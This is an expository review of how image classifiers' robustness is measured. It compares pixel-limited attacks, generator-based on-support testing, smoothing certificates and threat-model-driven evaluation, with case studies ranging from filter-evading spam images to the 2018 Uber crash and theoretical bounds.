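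The caption consists of n words or word fragments w_i, and p is the probability the model assigned to each one given those before it. A perplexity of 80 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 80 equally likely words. The search keeps only captions with a perplexity below 80, to remove those that read as nonsense.

SDXL, a diffusion model, produces one image from each remaining caption, and an object detector rejects any image in which it can't find a dragonfly. The accepted images go to a surrogate, a fairly weak classifier that stands in for the ones under test. The next round starts from the caption whose image gave the surrogate the highest loss, keeping the earlier edits. In one example, after three rounds the dragonfly was in front of a blurred pond, surrounded by tiny orbiting planets and perched on a porcelain teacup.

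Sivakumar and colleagues ran the search on ImageNet and four other classification datasets, then tested stronger classifiers that had not been used to choose the images. Accuracy fell by about 45%, and by about 23% in a similar test of models that answer questions about pictures. In a comparison that averaged four ImageNet classifiers, accuracy fell with each round, from 77.0% after one to 49.5% after two and 24.0% after three.

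The fall isn't explained by the images looking artificial, since accuracy dropped by no more than 1% when SDXL generated the same classes from unedited captions. The choice of generator mattered, at least early on. With PixArt-Σ, accuracy after one round was 61.3% instead of 77.0%, although the gap shrank to less than three points by the third round. A difference of nearly 16 points could easily change someone's verdict on a classifier, though Sivakumar and colleagues describe their results as independent of the generator.

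Searching through captions has the advantage of producing a description of each failure. Six surrogates often agreed on which edits were hardest. They agreed most often on the hot-air balloon, and three other classifiers were 11.9 points less accurate on images with that edit than on other edits of the same image. A developer could respond by collecting photographs with more varied objects, but couldn't tell what to collect from the noise pattern of a pixel attack. However, "balloon" is an ImageNet class, so some of the answers marked wrong may have named an object that was in the picture.

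The perplexity filter is a weak check on realism because it only measures whether a sentence reads naturally. "Surrounded by tiny orbiting planets" passes, although a dragonfly could never be photographed that way. The language model is instructed to make physically plausible edits, but no later step enforces this. The object detector also makes mistakes. In a check with seven people, about 16% of the images it passed did not show the labelled object.

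The classification results also can't show how close any photograph is to a failure. Every starting caption uses the same template, so the original photograph contributes only its label. The 45% is the difference between accuracy on ordinary photographs and on new scenes that the search selected for difficulty.

Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, stay closer to the photograph by editing it directly. A model that handles both images and text generates instructions for edits, such as a new background, different weather, or a change of material or colour, and an image editor carries them out. The search scores each result by the classifier's highest confidence in any wrong class minus its confidence in the true class, so a positive score means a mistake. It then refines and combines the best instructions. With at most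 100 queries per image, this method fooled all eight classifiers in the study more often than four earlier query-based attacks. The method checks each apparent success for plausibility, but it uses the same model that generated the instructions.

### Certificates along the directions in which data vary

Any of these searches can miss a failure. Niazi and colleagues instead adapted randomized smoothing, which normally adds equal noise in every pixel direction, so that its proof applies to the directions in which real images vary. They don't use a generator. For each image x, they find the k = 500 nearest images in the dataset, measured in l2, and compute the neighbours' covariance matrix:

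C = (1/(k − 1)) Σ (x_j − μ)(x_j − μ)ᵀ = U Λ Uᵀ

Here μ is the average of the neighbours x_j. The columns of U are perpendicular directions in image space, and the diagonal entries λ_i of Λ are the neighbours' variances along those directions. The method draws noise with covariance σ²C, so the noise is large in directions where the neighbours differ a lot and close to zero in directions where they hardly differ.

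The standard certificate requires equal noise in every direction, so Niazi and colleagues change the coordinates, a step called whitening. For an image x′ near x, they divide the displacement along each direction by the neighbours' standard deviation √λ_i:

x̃ = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (x′ − x)

In the new coordinates, the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, and the usual formula r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p) gives the radius of a ball in which the prediction can't change. Converting back to pixels stretches this ball into an ellipsoid around x, with a half-width of r√λ_i along direction i. If r is 0.5, the half-width is 2 in a direction where the neighbours' standard deviation is 4, and 0.05 where it is 0.1.

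The toy classifier that returns the sign of x1 + 10·x2 shows this trade-off. All the neighbours of the point (1, 0) lie on the horizontal axis, so the noise stays on the axis. With the exact value of p, the certificate extends a distance of 1 along the axis, which is the on-support distance r_in. Ordinary smoothing certifies a distance of only 0.10, which is the pixel distance r_unc. The new certificate extends further because it does not cover changes in the vertical direction, where the classifier is fragile.

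The main experiment used a network that decides whether a face in CelebA is smiling. Without noise, the network is right 92% of the time. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the smoothed classifier gives the right label with a valid certificate. At σ = 0.02, certified accuracy was 93% for ordinary smoothing and 92% for the new method. At σ = 0.5, ordinary smoothing fell to 45%, while the new method stayed at 92%.

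The 47-point gap makes the new method look far better than it is. Under the heavier noise, ordinary smoothing labeled every face "no smile", so its 45% is just the share of test faces that weren't smiling. People who use randomized smoothing also normally retrain the network on noisy images. Niazi and colleagues didn't, which put the ordinary method at a disadvantage.

Using the same σ also gives the two methods different amounts of noise. At σ = 0.5, the ordinary noise had a typical l2 length of 194, and the new noise only 30. When Niazi and colleagues shrank the ordinary noise to the length of the new noise, its certified accuracy rose to 80%, compared with 91% for their method in that run. Equal noise confined to the neighbours' directions reached 89%. Most of the original gap therefore came from the amount of noise. The directions mattered more at σ = 1, where the shrunken ordinary noise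 reached 47%, equal noise in the neighbours' directions reached 82%, and the full method reached 86%.

These figures come from only 100 test images, so the difference between 89% and 91% is two faces. The large gap between the original versions persisted when Niazi and colleagues tested up to 1,000 images, so it is not due to the small sample.

The certificates also cover different sets of images. Ordinary smoothing certifies a ball that extends in all 150,528 pixel directions, while the ellipsoid extends in at most 500 directions. The ball includes faint pixel changes that lie outside the ellipsoid, but the ellipsoid usually reaches further in the directions it covers. A higher certified accuracy for the ellipsoid therefore doesn't mean the classifier is safer overall.

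The ellipsoid is also small compared with the differences between real faces. At σ = 0.5, the average certified radius was 0.68 in whitened coordinates. Each of the roughly 500 directions has a variance of 1 in those coordinates, so a typical neighbour lies about √500, or 22, from the centre of the group. The guarantee therefore covers only about 3% of that distance, even though the noisy copies go about halfway.

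Another limitation is that the proof keeps the covariance fixed at the original image x, even when the classifier receives a changed image x′. A deployed system that received x′ wouldn't have x, so it would look up the neighbours of x′ and add differently shaped noise. The certificate doesn't cover the resulting prediction. Ordinary smoothing avoids this problem because it uses the same noise distribution for every image.

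The ellipsoid, which is built from neighbouring images instead of a generator, follows straight lines through pixel space. This is reasonable for CelebA, where all the faces are in roughly the same position. But in ordinary photographs, moving an object a few pixels to the side can change a large share of the pixel values, and the nearest images in l2 may be largely unrelated to the scene. Niazi and colleagues acknowledge that such images need further research.

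### Certificates through codes and text prompts

Smoothing can also be done through an actual generator. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to the latent code and takes the classifier's most common prediction on the resulting images. The standard formula then gives a radius around the code within which the smoothed classifier's prediction stays the same, however many pixels change. But the radius, like r_Z, depends on the generator's units, and the method requires the latent code of each image. The study used only generated images, mostly of birds and everyday objects. Its reference labels were the predictions on which two classifiers agreed, so its certificates show that predictions are stable, not that they are correct.

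Earlier certificates of this kind needed a generator trained on plenty of examples of each variation. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, avoid this by working with models such as CLIP, which convert images and text into points on the same sphere. To classify an image, the model picks the class whose text description is closest to it. Yang and colleagues describe a change with two prompts, such as "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", and the two text points define a plane. They rotate the part of the image's point that lies in this plane towards the second prompt and leave the rest alone. At angle φ, the lead of one class over another is

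m(φ) = A cos φ + B sin φ + C

where the image and the prompts determine A, B and C. Solving m(φ) = 0 for every pair of classes gives the exact angles at which the prediction can change. For one photograph of gyoza, the label stayed the same for the first 77% of the way towards "triangular" and then became "samosa".

This certificate is exact for the path on the sphere, but a photograph of more triangular gyoza may not lie on that path. Yang and colleagues calculated how much misalignment each certificate could tolerate, but did not estimate the actual misalignment. They did compare the share of each path on which the label stayed the same with the share for paths fitted to sequences of real photographs. For changes of viewpoint in aircraft photographs, the two shares differed by 26.8 percentage points on average when text prompts defined the change. The shares were identical for several other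 variations, but a perfect match is weak evidence if the label never changes along the real sequence.

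## The case for starting from the attackers and hazards of the deployed system

Both a pixel limit and a generator determine which images count before anyone has asked what the classifier is for. Some security researchers prefer to start with a threat model, which describes who might want the system to fail, what they know about it and what they can change. For accidents, the equivalent is a list of hazards. The test images are chosen last, and they may lie outside the pixel limit, the generator's support, or both.

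Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued for starting from the deployed system's attackers and hazards after surveying well over fifty papers on defences. Nearly all used the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image from the data and may change it by at most ε in some norm. Many justified the small limit by saying the change had to escape notice. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need an invisible change, and couldn't find a convincing example.

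### What attackers want, know and can do

Attackers differ in how specific an error they need. A pirate who streams a boxing match only needs the copyright detector to miss it, while a thief with a stolen phone needs the face recogniser to accept one particular person. Attackers also differ in their access to the network. Some may have its weights, but others can only submit images and read the answers, perhaps just a few times. For example, a social media site might ban an account after its first prohibited upload.

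Who moves first also matters. If attackers keep using the same method, the defender can collect examples and train on them, as spam filters do. Most defence papers assume the harder case, in which the defender publishes a fixed classifier and attackers then design inputs against it.

Gilmer and colleagues gave most attention to what the attacker may submit, and distinguished five cases.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
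|---|---|
| A given image with no visible change | No convincing example found |
| A given image, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view match past a copyright detector |
| Anything that looks to a person like a real input | Getting past cameras that search for banned visitors while guards watch |
| Anything that carries the required content | Spam, malware, or any objectionable picture |
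| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone with face recognition |

The pirate's viewers are on the pirate's side and will put up with cropping or a wide border. The banned visitors can wear any disguise that still looks like an uncovered face, so it is not useful to measure how much a disguise changes their undisguised faces.

The pixel test is closest to the first row of the table, but it fits poorly even there, because shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see but is usually a large change in any of the standard norms. On-support testing is closest to the third row, since a good generator produces images that look real. Neither test matches the last two rows, where the attacker has no reason to care whether the image looks natural.

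Attackers also choose the easiest method that works. Someone who wants self-driving cars to crash could put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down instead of putting stickers on it. Covering the sign or knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Signs also blow over, so a car has to cope with a missing one anyway. Similarly, a driver trying to avoid traffic fines gains little from a number plate that the software misreads, because a person may then check the photograph. A spray that overexposes the plate would defeat the human reviewer as well.

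### Errors that need no clever search

The simplest attack under the usual rules is to submit an unaltered image and hope the classifier gets it wrong. Gilmer and colleagues called this the test set attack. Adversarial training often makes it easier by lowering accuracy on unaltered images. Suppose an ordinary network mislabels 5% of these images, and adversarial training lowers its accuracy by 7.9 percentage points, Bunzel's average for CIFAR-10. An attacker submitting images at random would then need about 8 attempts on average to find an error, instead of 20.

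Gilmer and colleagues also tried less restricted attacks on Madry and colleagues' MNIST network, which was then the best defence against l-infinity changes of up to 0.3. They treated the network as a stand-in for a filter on prohibited pictures, so the attacker only had to keep the digit readable. One attack changed the background freely but kept every pixel within two steps of a bright one unchanged, and it reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Another attack drew a straight line across the image at a random angle. It didn't use the network's weights or training data, and it found an error after a median of six queries.

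Raising ε would not solve this problem. The images with altered backgrounds were so far from the originals that a limit loose enough to include them would also have included images of other digits.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, took a different view in it. He thought that the total volume of errors was usually irrelevant, and that for security it matters more whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it, and use it against other models. An attack that takes a single PGD-style step produces only one altered version of each image, a tiny fraction of all possible images, yet that version fools most undefended networks.

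Goodfellow therefore wanted developers to estimate how often an attacker would be present. If a defence lowers clean accuracy by a and raises robust accuracy by b, it increases the share of correct answers overall only when the share of attacked inputs exceeds

p = a / (a + b)

In an example the paper reproduces, one defence was worth using only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs. For a network that lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy and gained 70 points of robust accuracy, the threshold would be about 10%. This calculation assumes that attackers use exactly the kind of change the test allows, and that every error does the same harm. Even with few attackers, the defence could be worthwhile if each successful attack did much more damage than an ordinary mistake.

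### A contest with human judges

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that needed neither a norm nor a generator. Defenders would submit a classifier that answered "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", along with its code and weights. Attackers could then submit any picture. They would win if every human judge agreed that it clearly showed a bird or a bicycle and the classifier named the other.

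The rules required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures, to stop a classifier from abstaining on everything. The classifier could still abstain on every attack without penalty. This suits systems with a safe fallback, though abstaining can be expensive. For example, an upload filter that abstained on every odd picture would send all of them to human moderators.

Half of the prize money was to go to the first defence that survived for 90 days after the organizers offered a prize for breaking it, and the rest was to go to attackers. Each week, the organizers would publish the new attacks and have people check them. A team could submit at most ten attacks a day because of the cost of human judges.

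Before opening the contest, the organizers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. Two made small pixel changes, one limited in l-infinity and the other in l2, and the third rotated and shifted the picture. The scoring let classifiers leave a fifth of the pictures unanswered. According to the project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, an undefended network trained on ImageNet scored 100% on the unaltered pictures and 92.2% on the rotated and shifted ones, but 1.6% under the l-infinity attack and 4.0% under the l2 attack. In December 2019, a network submitted by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato scored 100% on the unaltered pictures and under all three attacks.

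The full contest seems never to have opened. In April 2020 the organizers wrote that they were verifying the winning entry and preparing the launch, and that notice is still on the project's page. As of October 2024, the last change to the code was from September 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The perfect warm-up score shows that a classifier can withstand three attacks known in advance. Brown and colleagues had predicted that many entries would be tailored to those attacks and fail against others, and the open contest was supposed to reveal those failures.

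Others have since taken up the idea. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes a contest to find more realistic ways to produce unrestricted attacks, using 15,000 ImageNet pictures.

The bird-or-bicycle contest would have only partly answered Gilmer and colleagues. It removed the limit on how much an image could be changed, but no deployed system sorts birds from bicycles, so no real attacker's goals or costs shaped the rules. Brown and colleagues wanted classifiers that never make a confident mistake on a clear picture, because such classifiers would also be safe against accidents.

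### Traffic signs and the cars that read them

Some attackers have good reason to prefer subtle changes, because a sign that looks normal may stay up longer than one covered with a bag. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The researchers had no access to the system's weights. They printed speed-limit signs with alterations designed to be less noticeable to people, and these signs consistently fooled one car's system in real driving.

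In tests on a wider range of commercial systems, presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025, attacks succeeded much less often overall than earlier papers had led people to expect. Some published attacks worked every time against particular functions of particular systems, but that success did not generalize.

One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly remember signs. Once the car has recognised a sign at some location, it can keep that sign in memory even if the camera loses it in later frames, so an attack has to succeed in every frame to hide a real sign. If the car saw the sign in 20 frames and the attack had an independent 95% chance of hiding it in each, the sign would stay hidden throughout only 36% of the time.

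The same memory could help someone who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because recognising the sign in a single frame might be enough. A fake that fools the classifier in 5% of frames would then succeed 64% of the time over 20 frames, if the frames were independent. Successive video frames are not, so the true figures would differ. Still, a score for single images can greatly overstate one danger and understate another in the same car.

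### Pictures sent to a filter

An upload filter should be the best case for the pixel test, because the sender controls every pixel. In *Stealthy Porn* (2019), Yuan, Tang and colleagues examined how senders use that control. They collected about four million images from two Chinese platforms, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, and looked for sexual pictures that advertised illicit products and had been altered to evade filters.

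Their program first kept images that contained text or a QR code, since an advertisement has to tell buyers how to contact the seller. It then located the people in each image and checked those regions separately, because the advertiser can't obscure everything without losing the audience. Finally, it ran four widely used filters, including Google's and Yahoo's, and kept the 4,353 images that at least one of them missed.

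| Alteration | Share of the images |
|---|---|
| Added noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 3.7% |
| Added texture, such as a brick wall | 3.0% |
| Transparency and overlays | 1.0% |

Many images combined several of these easily visible alterations. Yuan and colleagues also searched for images with almost invisible changes that evaded all four filters, and found none. To check that their program could detect such images, they made 200 with a standard gradient-based attack on Yahoo's filter. The program detected 196.

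All four filters missed the same 35.6% of the images. Yuan and colleagues had selected images that at least one filter missed, so this isn't the filters' failure rate on uploads in general. But it suggests that the filters shared weaknesses. Each one detected between 28.5% and 39.7% of the images, and if their failures had been independent, all four would have missed only about 19%.

Neither of the other two measures would have covered most of these pictures. Rotating an image by 45 degrees or covering part of it with a sticker goes far beyond the usual pixel limits. A generator trained on ordinary photographs might never produce a rotated picture with a brick texture and a QR code. A tester who had seen a few hundred of the spammers' images could have made similar ones with basic editing software. Yuan and colleagues did this with 250 explicit pictures and found weaknesses that were easy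 to describe. For example, rotating a picture by 45 or 135 degrees made it much harder for Google's and Yahoo's filters to detect, while rotating it by 90 or 180 degrees made little difference.

The spammers' other habits also affect how well a defence would work. In one campaign of 1,325 images, 1,238 were variants of the same picture, so a filter that recognised the picture could have stopped most of them. Baidu had closed 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts involved by the end of August 2018. But many of the accounts on the two platforms had been taken over from legitimate users, so losing one may not have hindered the spammers much.

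The data come from two platforms in one country and are now about eight years old, but evidence from other fields supports the same conclusion. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) concluded that real attackers use simple tactics to get past machine-learning systems. Several of these researchers worked at security companies and one at Meta, and their evidence includes 100 real phishing pages that had evaded detection.

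Defenders of worst-case testing can reply that an attacker doesn't need gradients to find the same errors. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack that uses gradients to decide which parts of a file to change. It suggests that a real attacker could do something similar by trying random changes and keeping the best. This is plausible, but it is an assumption that isn't based on observing real attackers.

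*Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that attacks that use only a system's answers are also less effective against real cloud services than in published studies, which report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries per image. The paper attributes the difference to common mistakes in the earlier experiments.

### A fatal crash with no attacker

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. No one had tampered with the car or the scene. In its 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board distinguished the failure to recognise her from several other failures.

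The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next few seconds, the software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. The designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

These labelling errors were so harmful because each time the label changed, the rest of the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore kept treating her as a new object and failed to predict that she would walk in front of the car. A system that kept her positions might have detected that something was moving into its lane, whatever label it gave the object.

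The software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, and it did not brake hard then because Uber had programmed a one-second delay to avoid sudden braking for false alarms. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off while the automated system was driving. The safety operator, who was supposed to take over, had been looking at her phone. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

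A better robustness score on either measure might not have prevented most of this chain of events. No faint pixel changes were involved. An image generator could have produced a picture of a woman with a bicycle in the middle of a dark road, but a test that scored only the label would not have detected the discarded positions or the braking delay. The test would also have used only camera images, while the car relied on radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

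### Tests built around driving hazards

Self-driving car companies increasingly use generators to test the whole driving system. A learned world model predicts what the car's sensors would record next, given what the car does, so the driving software can brake or steer in a generated scene and receive the resulting sensor data. Wayve's GAIA-2, introduced in 2025, generates video for several cameras and lets the tester set the weather, the road layout and the positions of other road users. In February 2026, Waymo described a world model based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates lidar data as well as camera images, including for rare events such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

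These tools combine on-support testing with starting from hazards. People choose a dangerous situation, and the generator supplies the details. The result still depends on whether the generated sensor data resemble what the car would record, and the companies describing these tools are testing their own cars with them.

Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SEFAR*, start from a written requirement instead. One of their rules, based on the Virginia driving code, says that the car must not accelerate if another vehicle is in the same lane and less than 10 metres ahead. Let φ be the condition in the rule, ψ the required behaviour and N the network. They take real images for which the network obeys the rule and use a diffusion model to change a feature f that should not matter, such as the other vehicle's colour. If Δ(x, f) is the edited image, the network passes when

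φ(Δ(x, f)) implies ψ(N(Δ(x, f)))

A second model searches the failures for common features, and the next round of edits explores those features in more detail. In the driving example, changing the vehicle ahead to blue, green or teal consistently led to failures, though teal was not on the testers' original list. For a network that detects large rocks on Mars, the search found that dust storms caused failures, although the available data contained no dust storms.

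This test can identify which rule the network broke, which is more useful to a developer than a drop in accuracy. But it is valid only if each edit leaves the condition φ true. If the editor replaces a small car with a truck that appears to be 12 metres away, accelerating no longer breaks the rule.

Current standards also call for developers to start with the intended use. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 international specification on AI in road vehicles, manufacturers derive an AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's hazards, then argue from evidence that the component meets them. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be resilient to errors and faults in their surroundings, and developers must, where appropriate, guard against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

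The article specifies no norm, size limit or generator, so either kind of test could serve as evidence. It applies to only some of the systems discussed here. It would generally cover cameras that search crowds for banned visitors, but cars fall mainly under separate EU rules on vehicle approval, and upload filters are not on the act's list of high-risk uses.

### Replies from the other two sides

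The Tempe crash is also critics' best argument against starting from hazards. Uber's designers had in effect worked from a list of situations that left out pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. A threat model can leave out an attacker in the same way. A guarantee against every small pixel change would not have helped in Tempe, but it doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing the particular attack or hazard.

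Supporters of the pixel test also have a practical reason for using small changes, as Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge. An image very close to a labelled one can safely be given the same label, so a computer can score millions of altered images without human judges. Goodfellow and others originally offered the test as a toy problem, hoping that its solution would carry over to harder ones. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues thought this had not happened, because the best defences were trained on the same kind of change the test uses and seemed to fail against other kinds. In a footnote, Goodfellow defended research on small changes as basic science that might later help with security.

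Gilmer and colleagues also had trouble replacing the test. No formula can determine whether a change preserves an image's content, and the best automatic measures of similarity are neural networks, which have weaknesses too. As a stopgap, they suggested training on some kinds of visible change and testing on others that the developers held out. This measures whether a defence works against kinds of change it wasn't trained on, but someone still has to choose the changes.

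Supporters of on-support testing can answer that a generator can find failures without anyone first listing the attacks. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, took a GAN that produced realistic digits and continued its training with an extra reward for digits that a particular classifier got wrong. The classifier they studied most closely was one of Kolter and Wong's certified networks. People confirmed the intended digit in 80% of the images that fooled it.

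Dunn and colleagues then tried to train a classifier to resist the attack. In each round, they added 80,000 of the generated digits to its training data and let the generator adapt again. After 30 rounds, the generator could still fool the classifier more than 80% of the time. A defender who trains only on a catalogue of past attacks may therefore remain vulnerable to new ones.

The adapted generator, however, may produce images that the original could not. Its images were also less realistic. Asked to pick the generated digit out of ten images, people missed it about half the time; they would have missed it 90% of the time if the generated digits had been perfectly realistic. On ImageNet, a standard score for image quality typically fell from 70 to 12 when the generator had to make the classifier choose a particular wrong class. Dunn and colleagues accepted this because they counted any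 recognisable image as a valid attack, even if it was unrealistic. That rule suits an upload filter, whose attackers can send any image, better than a road camera, which captures only physical scenes.

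## How the two measures are related mathematically

The toy classifier with the tilted boundary makes no mistakes on its support, yet a pixel change of length 0.10 can fool it. Fawzi and colleagues proved that a good on-support score can in principle be converted into a good pixel score, with a loss of at most half the distance. They also proved an upper limit on both distances that holds for every classifier. Both results depend on the generator, and the conversion requires a search that can be extremely slow.

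### An upper limit for every classifier

The limit rests on two assumptions. The codes come from a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, and the generator is smooth, so a short step in the code can't change the image very much. In the simplest version, a number L, the Lipschitz constant, caps the rate of change:

‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ L · ‖z − z′‖₂

Fawzi and colleagues allow a more general cap, which also covers generators that jump between separate groups of images. They assume nothing about the classifier, so it could be a neural network, a lookup table or a person.

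The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a result from the 1970s. Let A be any set of codes with probability Φ(a), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. Adding every code within a distance t of A gives a set with probability at least Φ(a + t). The probability is exactly Φ(a + t) when A is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and a curved or broken boundary can only make it larger.

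The inequality doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. A code with 100 entries has a length of about 10, but its distance from a flat boundary through the centre is the absolute value of a single standard normal number. That number is between -2 and 2 for 95% of codes, so those codes lie within 2 of the boundary.

To apply this to a classifier, pick a label i and let A be the codes whose images receive any other label. Write the probability of A as Φ(a_i). After widening by t, the set has a probability of at least Φ(a_i + t). Subtracting A leaves the codes with label i that have a differently labelled code within t, so these have a probability of at least Φ(a_i + t) − Φ(a_i). Each code has exactly one label, so the contributions of all the labels add up. A step of length t in the code moves the image by at most L·t, and setting t = η/L gives the theorem:

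P(r_in(x) ≤ η) ≥ Σ_i [Φ(a_i + η/L) − Φ(a_i)]

If no label covers more than half of the images, the right-hand side is at least 1 − √(π/2) · e^(−η²/2L²).

For example, a generator with L = 1 and 100 latent dimensions could copy the code into 100 pixel values and leave the rest at zero. A typical image would then have a norm of just under 10. For η = 2, the simpler formula gives 1 − 1.253 × 0.135, or 0.83. A change of length 2, about a fifth of the typical norm, can therefore change the prediction on at least 83% of the images, whatever the classifier. The full sum raises this minimum to 95% for two equally common labels and 99.5% for ten. Because r_unc never exceeds r_in, the same limit applies to pixel changes.

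With 10,000 latent dimensions and the same L, a typical image has a norm of about 100, so a change of length 2 is 2% of that norm. This is why Fawzi and colleagues warn that smooth generators with many latent dimensions make every classifier vulnerable to relatively small changes.

A classifier can do much worse than the limit. Suppose it divides the 100-dimensional code space into cubes with sides of length one and labels them alternately, like a checkerboard. A step of 0.05 is then enough to change the label for more than 99% of codes, compared with 4% for a classifier with a single flat boundary through the centre. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that the most robust classifiers have flat boundaries in code space, although these boundaries may be strongly curved in pixel space.

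They also proved that a single change to an image can often alter the predictions of two classifiers. Suppose each classifier mislabels at most 1% of the generated images, so that they disagree on at most 2%. Suppose also that neither gives any one label to more than 48% of the images. In the example with L = 1, for at least 79% of the images there is then a change of length 2 that alters both predictions. An attacker might find such a change using their own classifier and then use it against someone else's.

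All these figures describe generated images. For real images, Fawzi and colleagues add an error term δ, the 1-Wasserstein distance between the real and the generated images. This is the smallest average distance by which someone would have to move the images in one collection to turn it into the other. With φ for the normal density, the version for a Lipschitz generator is:

average r_unc ≤ L · Σ_i [φ(a_i) − a_i · Φ(−a_i)] + δ

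The proof pairs each real image with a generated one so that the average distance between them is δ. If the classifier labels the two differently, changing the real image into the generated one is enough to change the label. If it labels them the same, a further change is needed, from the generated image to the nearest generated image with another label. With L = 1 and two equally common labels, the average pixel distance needed to change the label is at most 0.80 + δ. For images with a typical norm of 10, a δ of 0.5 gives a limit of 1.3, which is fairly tight. A δ of 5 gives a limit of 5.8, which is more than half the norm and too loose to be of much use to a developer.

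### Changes that are correct

The theorem puts an upper limit on the distance to a change in the classifier's prediction. The new prediction can be correct, as it was in the two-dimensional example. If the true label in the 100-dimensional example is the sign of the code's first entry, a classifier that returns this sign makes no mistakes on the support, but 95% of the images are still within a distance of 2 of a point where its prediction changes.

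This holds beyond the example because the true labels themselves form a classifier, so the theorem applies to them too. It therefore can't prove that every classifier makes errors on the support. Fawzi and colleagues used the same reasoning to conclude that if small changes never fool human viewers, a smooth generator with very many latent dimensions can't be an accurate model of natural images.

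A conference reviewer of the paper by Fawzi and colleagues raised a related objection. Averaging the codes of two people's faces gives a code that is even more probable under the normal distribution, and the resulting face could pass for either person. A small change makes it look more like one or the other. The reviewer suspected that the theorem measures this kind of overlap between classes and has little to do with why neural networks fail on real photographs.

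The objection seems right for continuous generators, because their support is always connected. A continuous generator that produces both cats and dogs must also produce images in between that are hard to classify as either, whether or not anything like them exists in reality. Ordinary networks also change their predictions under pixel changes far smaller than the theorem requires, so the theorem can't be the main explanation for their weakness.

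### Limits that count only errors

Zhang and colleagues dealt with both problems. They used conditional generators, which have a separate function g_i for each class, so the classes no longer have to touch. They also applied the isoperimetric inequality to the classifier's errors instead of its labels.

Let e_i be the classifier's error rate on generated images of class i. The codes that lead to errors form a set with probability e_i. Widening this set by ε/L_i, where L_i is the Lipschitz constant of g_i, adds only codes whose images are within ε of an error. The share of images within ε of an on-support error is therefore at least

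Σ_i p_i · Φ( Φ⁻¹(e_i) + ε/L_i ) − δ

Here p_i is the share of images in class i, and δ is now an allowance for codes around which the generator changes faster than L_i. Suppose the error rate is 5% in every class, ε/L_i is 1 and δ is negligible. Since Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.64, the formula gives Φ(−0.64), or 26%, so robust accuracy can't exceed 74%. With an error rate of 1%, the limit rises to 91%. If the classifier makes no errors, the formula gives zero and doesn't limit robust accuracy.

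To estimate L_i, Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 codes per class, tried 2,000 neighbours of each, and recorded how far the images moved relative to the codes. For generated MNIST digits, the estimates ranged from 7.8 to 11.0, compared with 27.0 for a single generator covering all the digits. They point out that with the larger value, the earlier theorem sets no limit for changes up to length 3. This is true of the theorem's simplified formula, but the full sum with ten equally common labels still implies that a change of length 3 or less can alter the prediction for at least 18% of images.

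They then trained classifiers on the generated images and compared their robust accuracy under PGD with the ceilings. To calculate the ceilings, they assumed error rates of 1.5% for MNIST and 15% for ten ImageNet classes, which are close to the best results on clean images.

| Generated images | Size of change (l2) | Ceiling on robust accuracy | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 98.2% | 94.8% |
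| MNIST | 2 | 97.8% | 83.5% |
| MNIST | 3 | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 1 | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 2 | 81.8% | 49.1% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 3 | 80.0% | 27.8% |

The true ceilings may be higher. Random neighbours rarely include the direction in which the generator changes fastest, so the estimates of L_i are too low, and a larger L_i would raise the ceiling. The gap between classifiers and the ceiling could come from poor training methods, or the theorem could be loose, meaning that no classifier can reach the ceiling.

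Zhang and colleagues searched the support for errors near each image. On-support robust accuracy was well above pixel robust accuracy and closer to the upper limit, especially for ImageNet. They also proved that any classifier can be turned into one whose pixel robustness equals the original's on-support robustness. The new classifier keeps the original's answers on the support and gives every other image its true label, so it makes no errors off the support. Better pixel robustness must therefore be possible, provided the search didn't miss many errors.

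That construction converts on-support robustness into pixel robustness without loss, but nobody can build it because it requires the true label of every image outside the support, including images of pure static.

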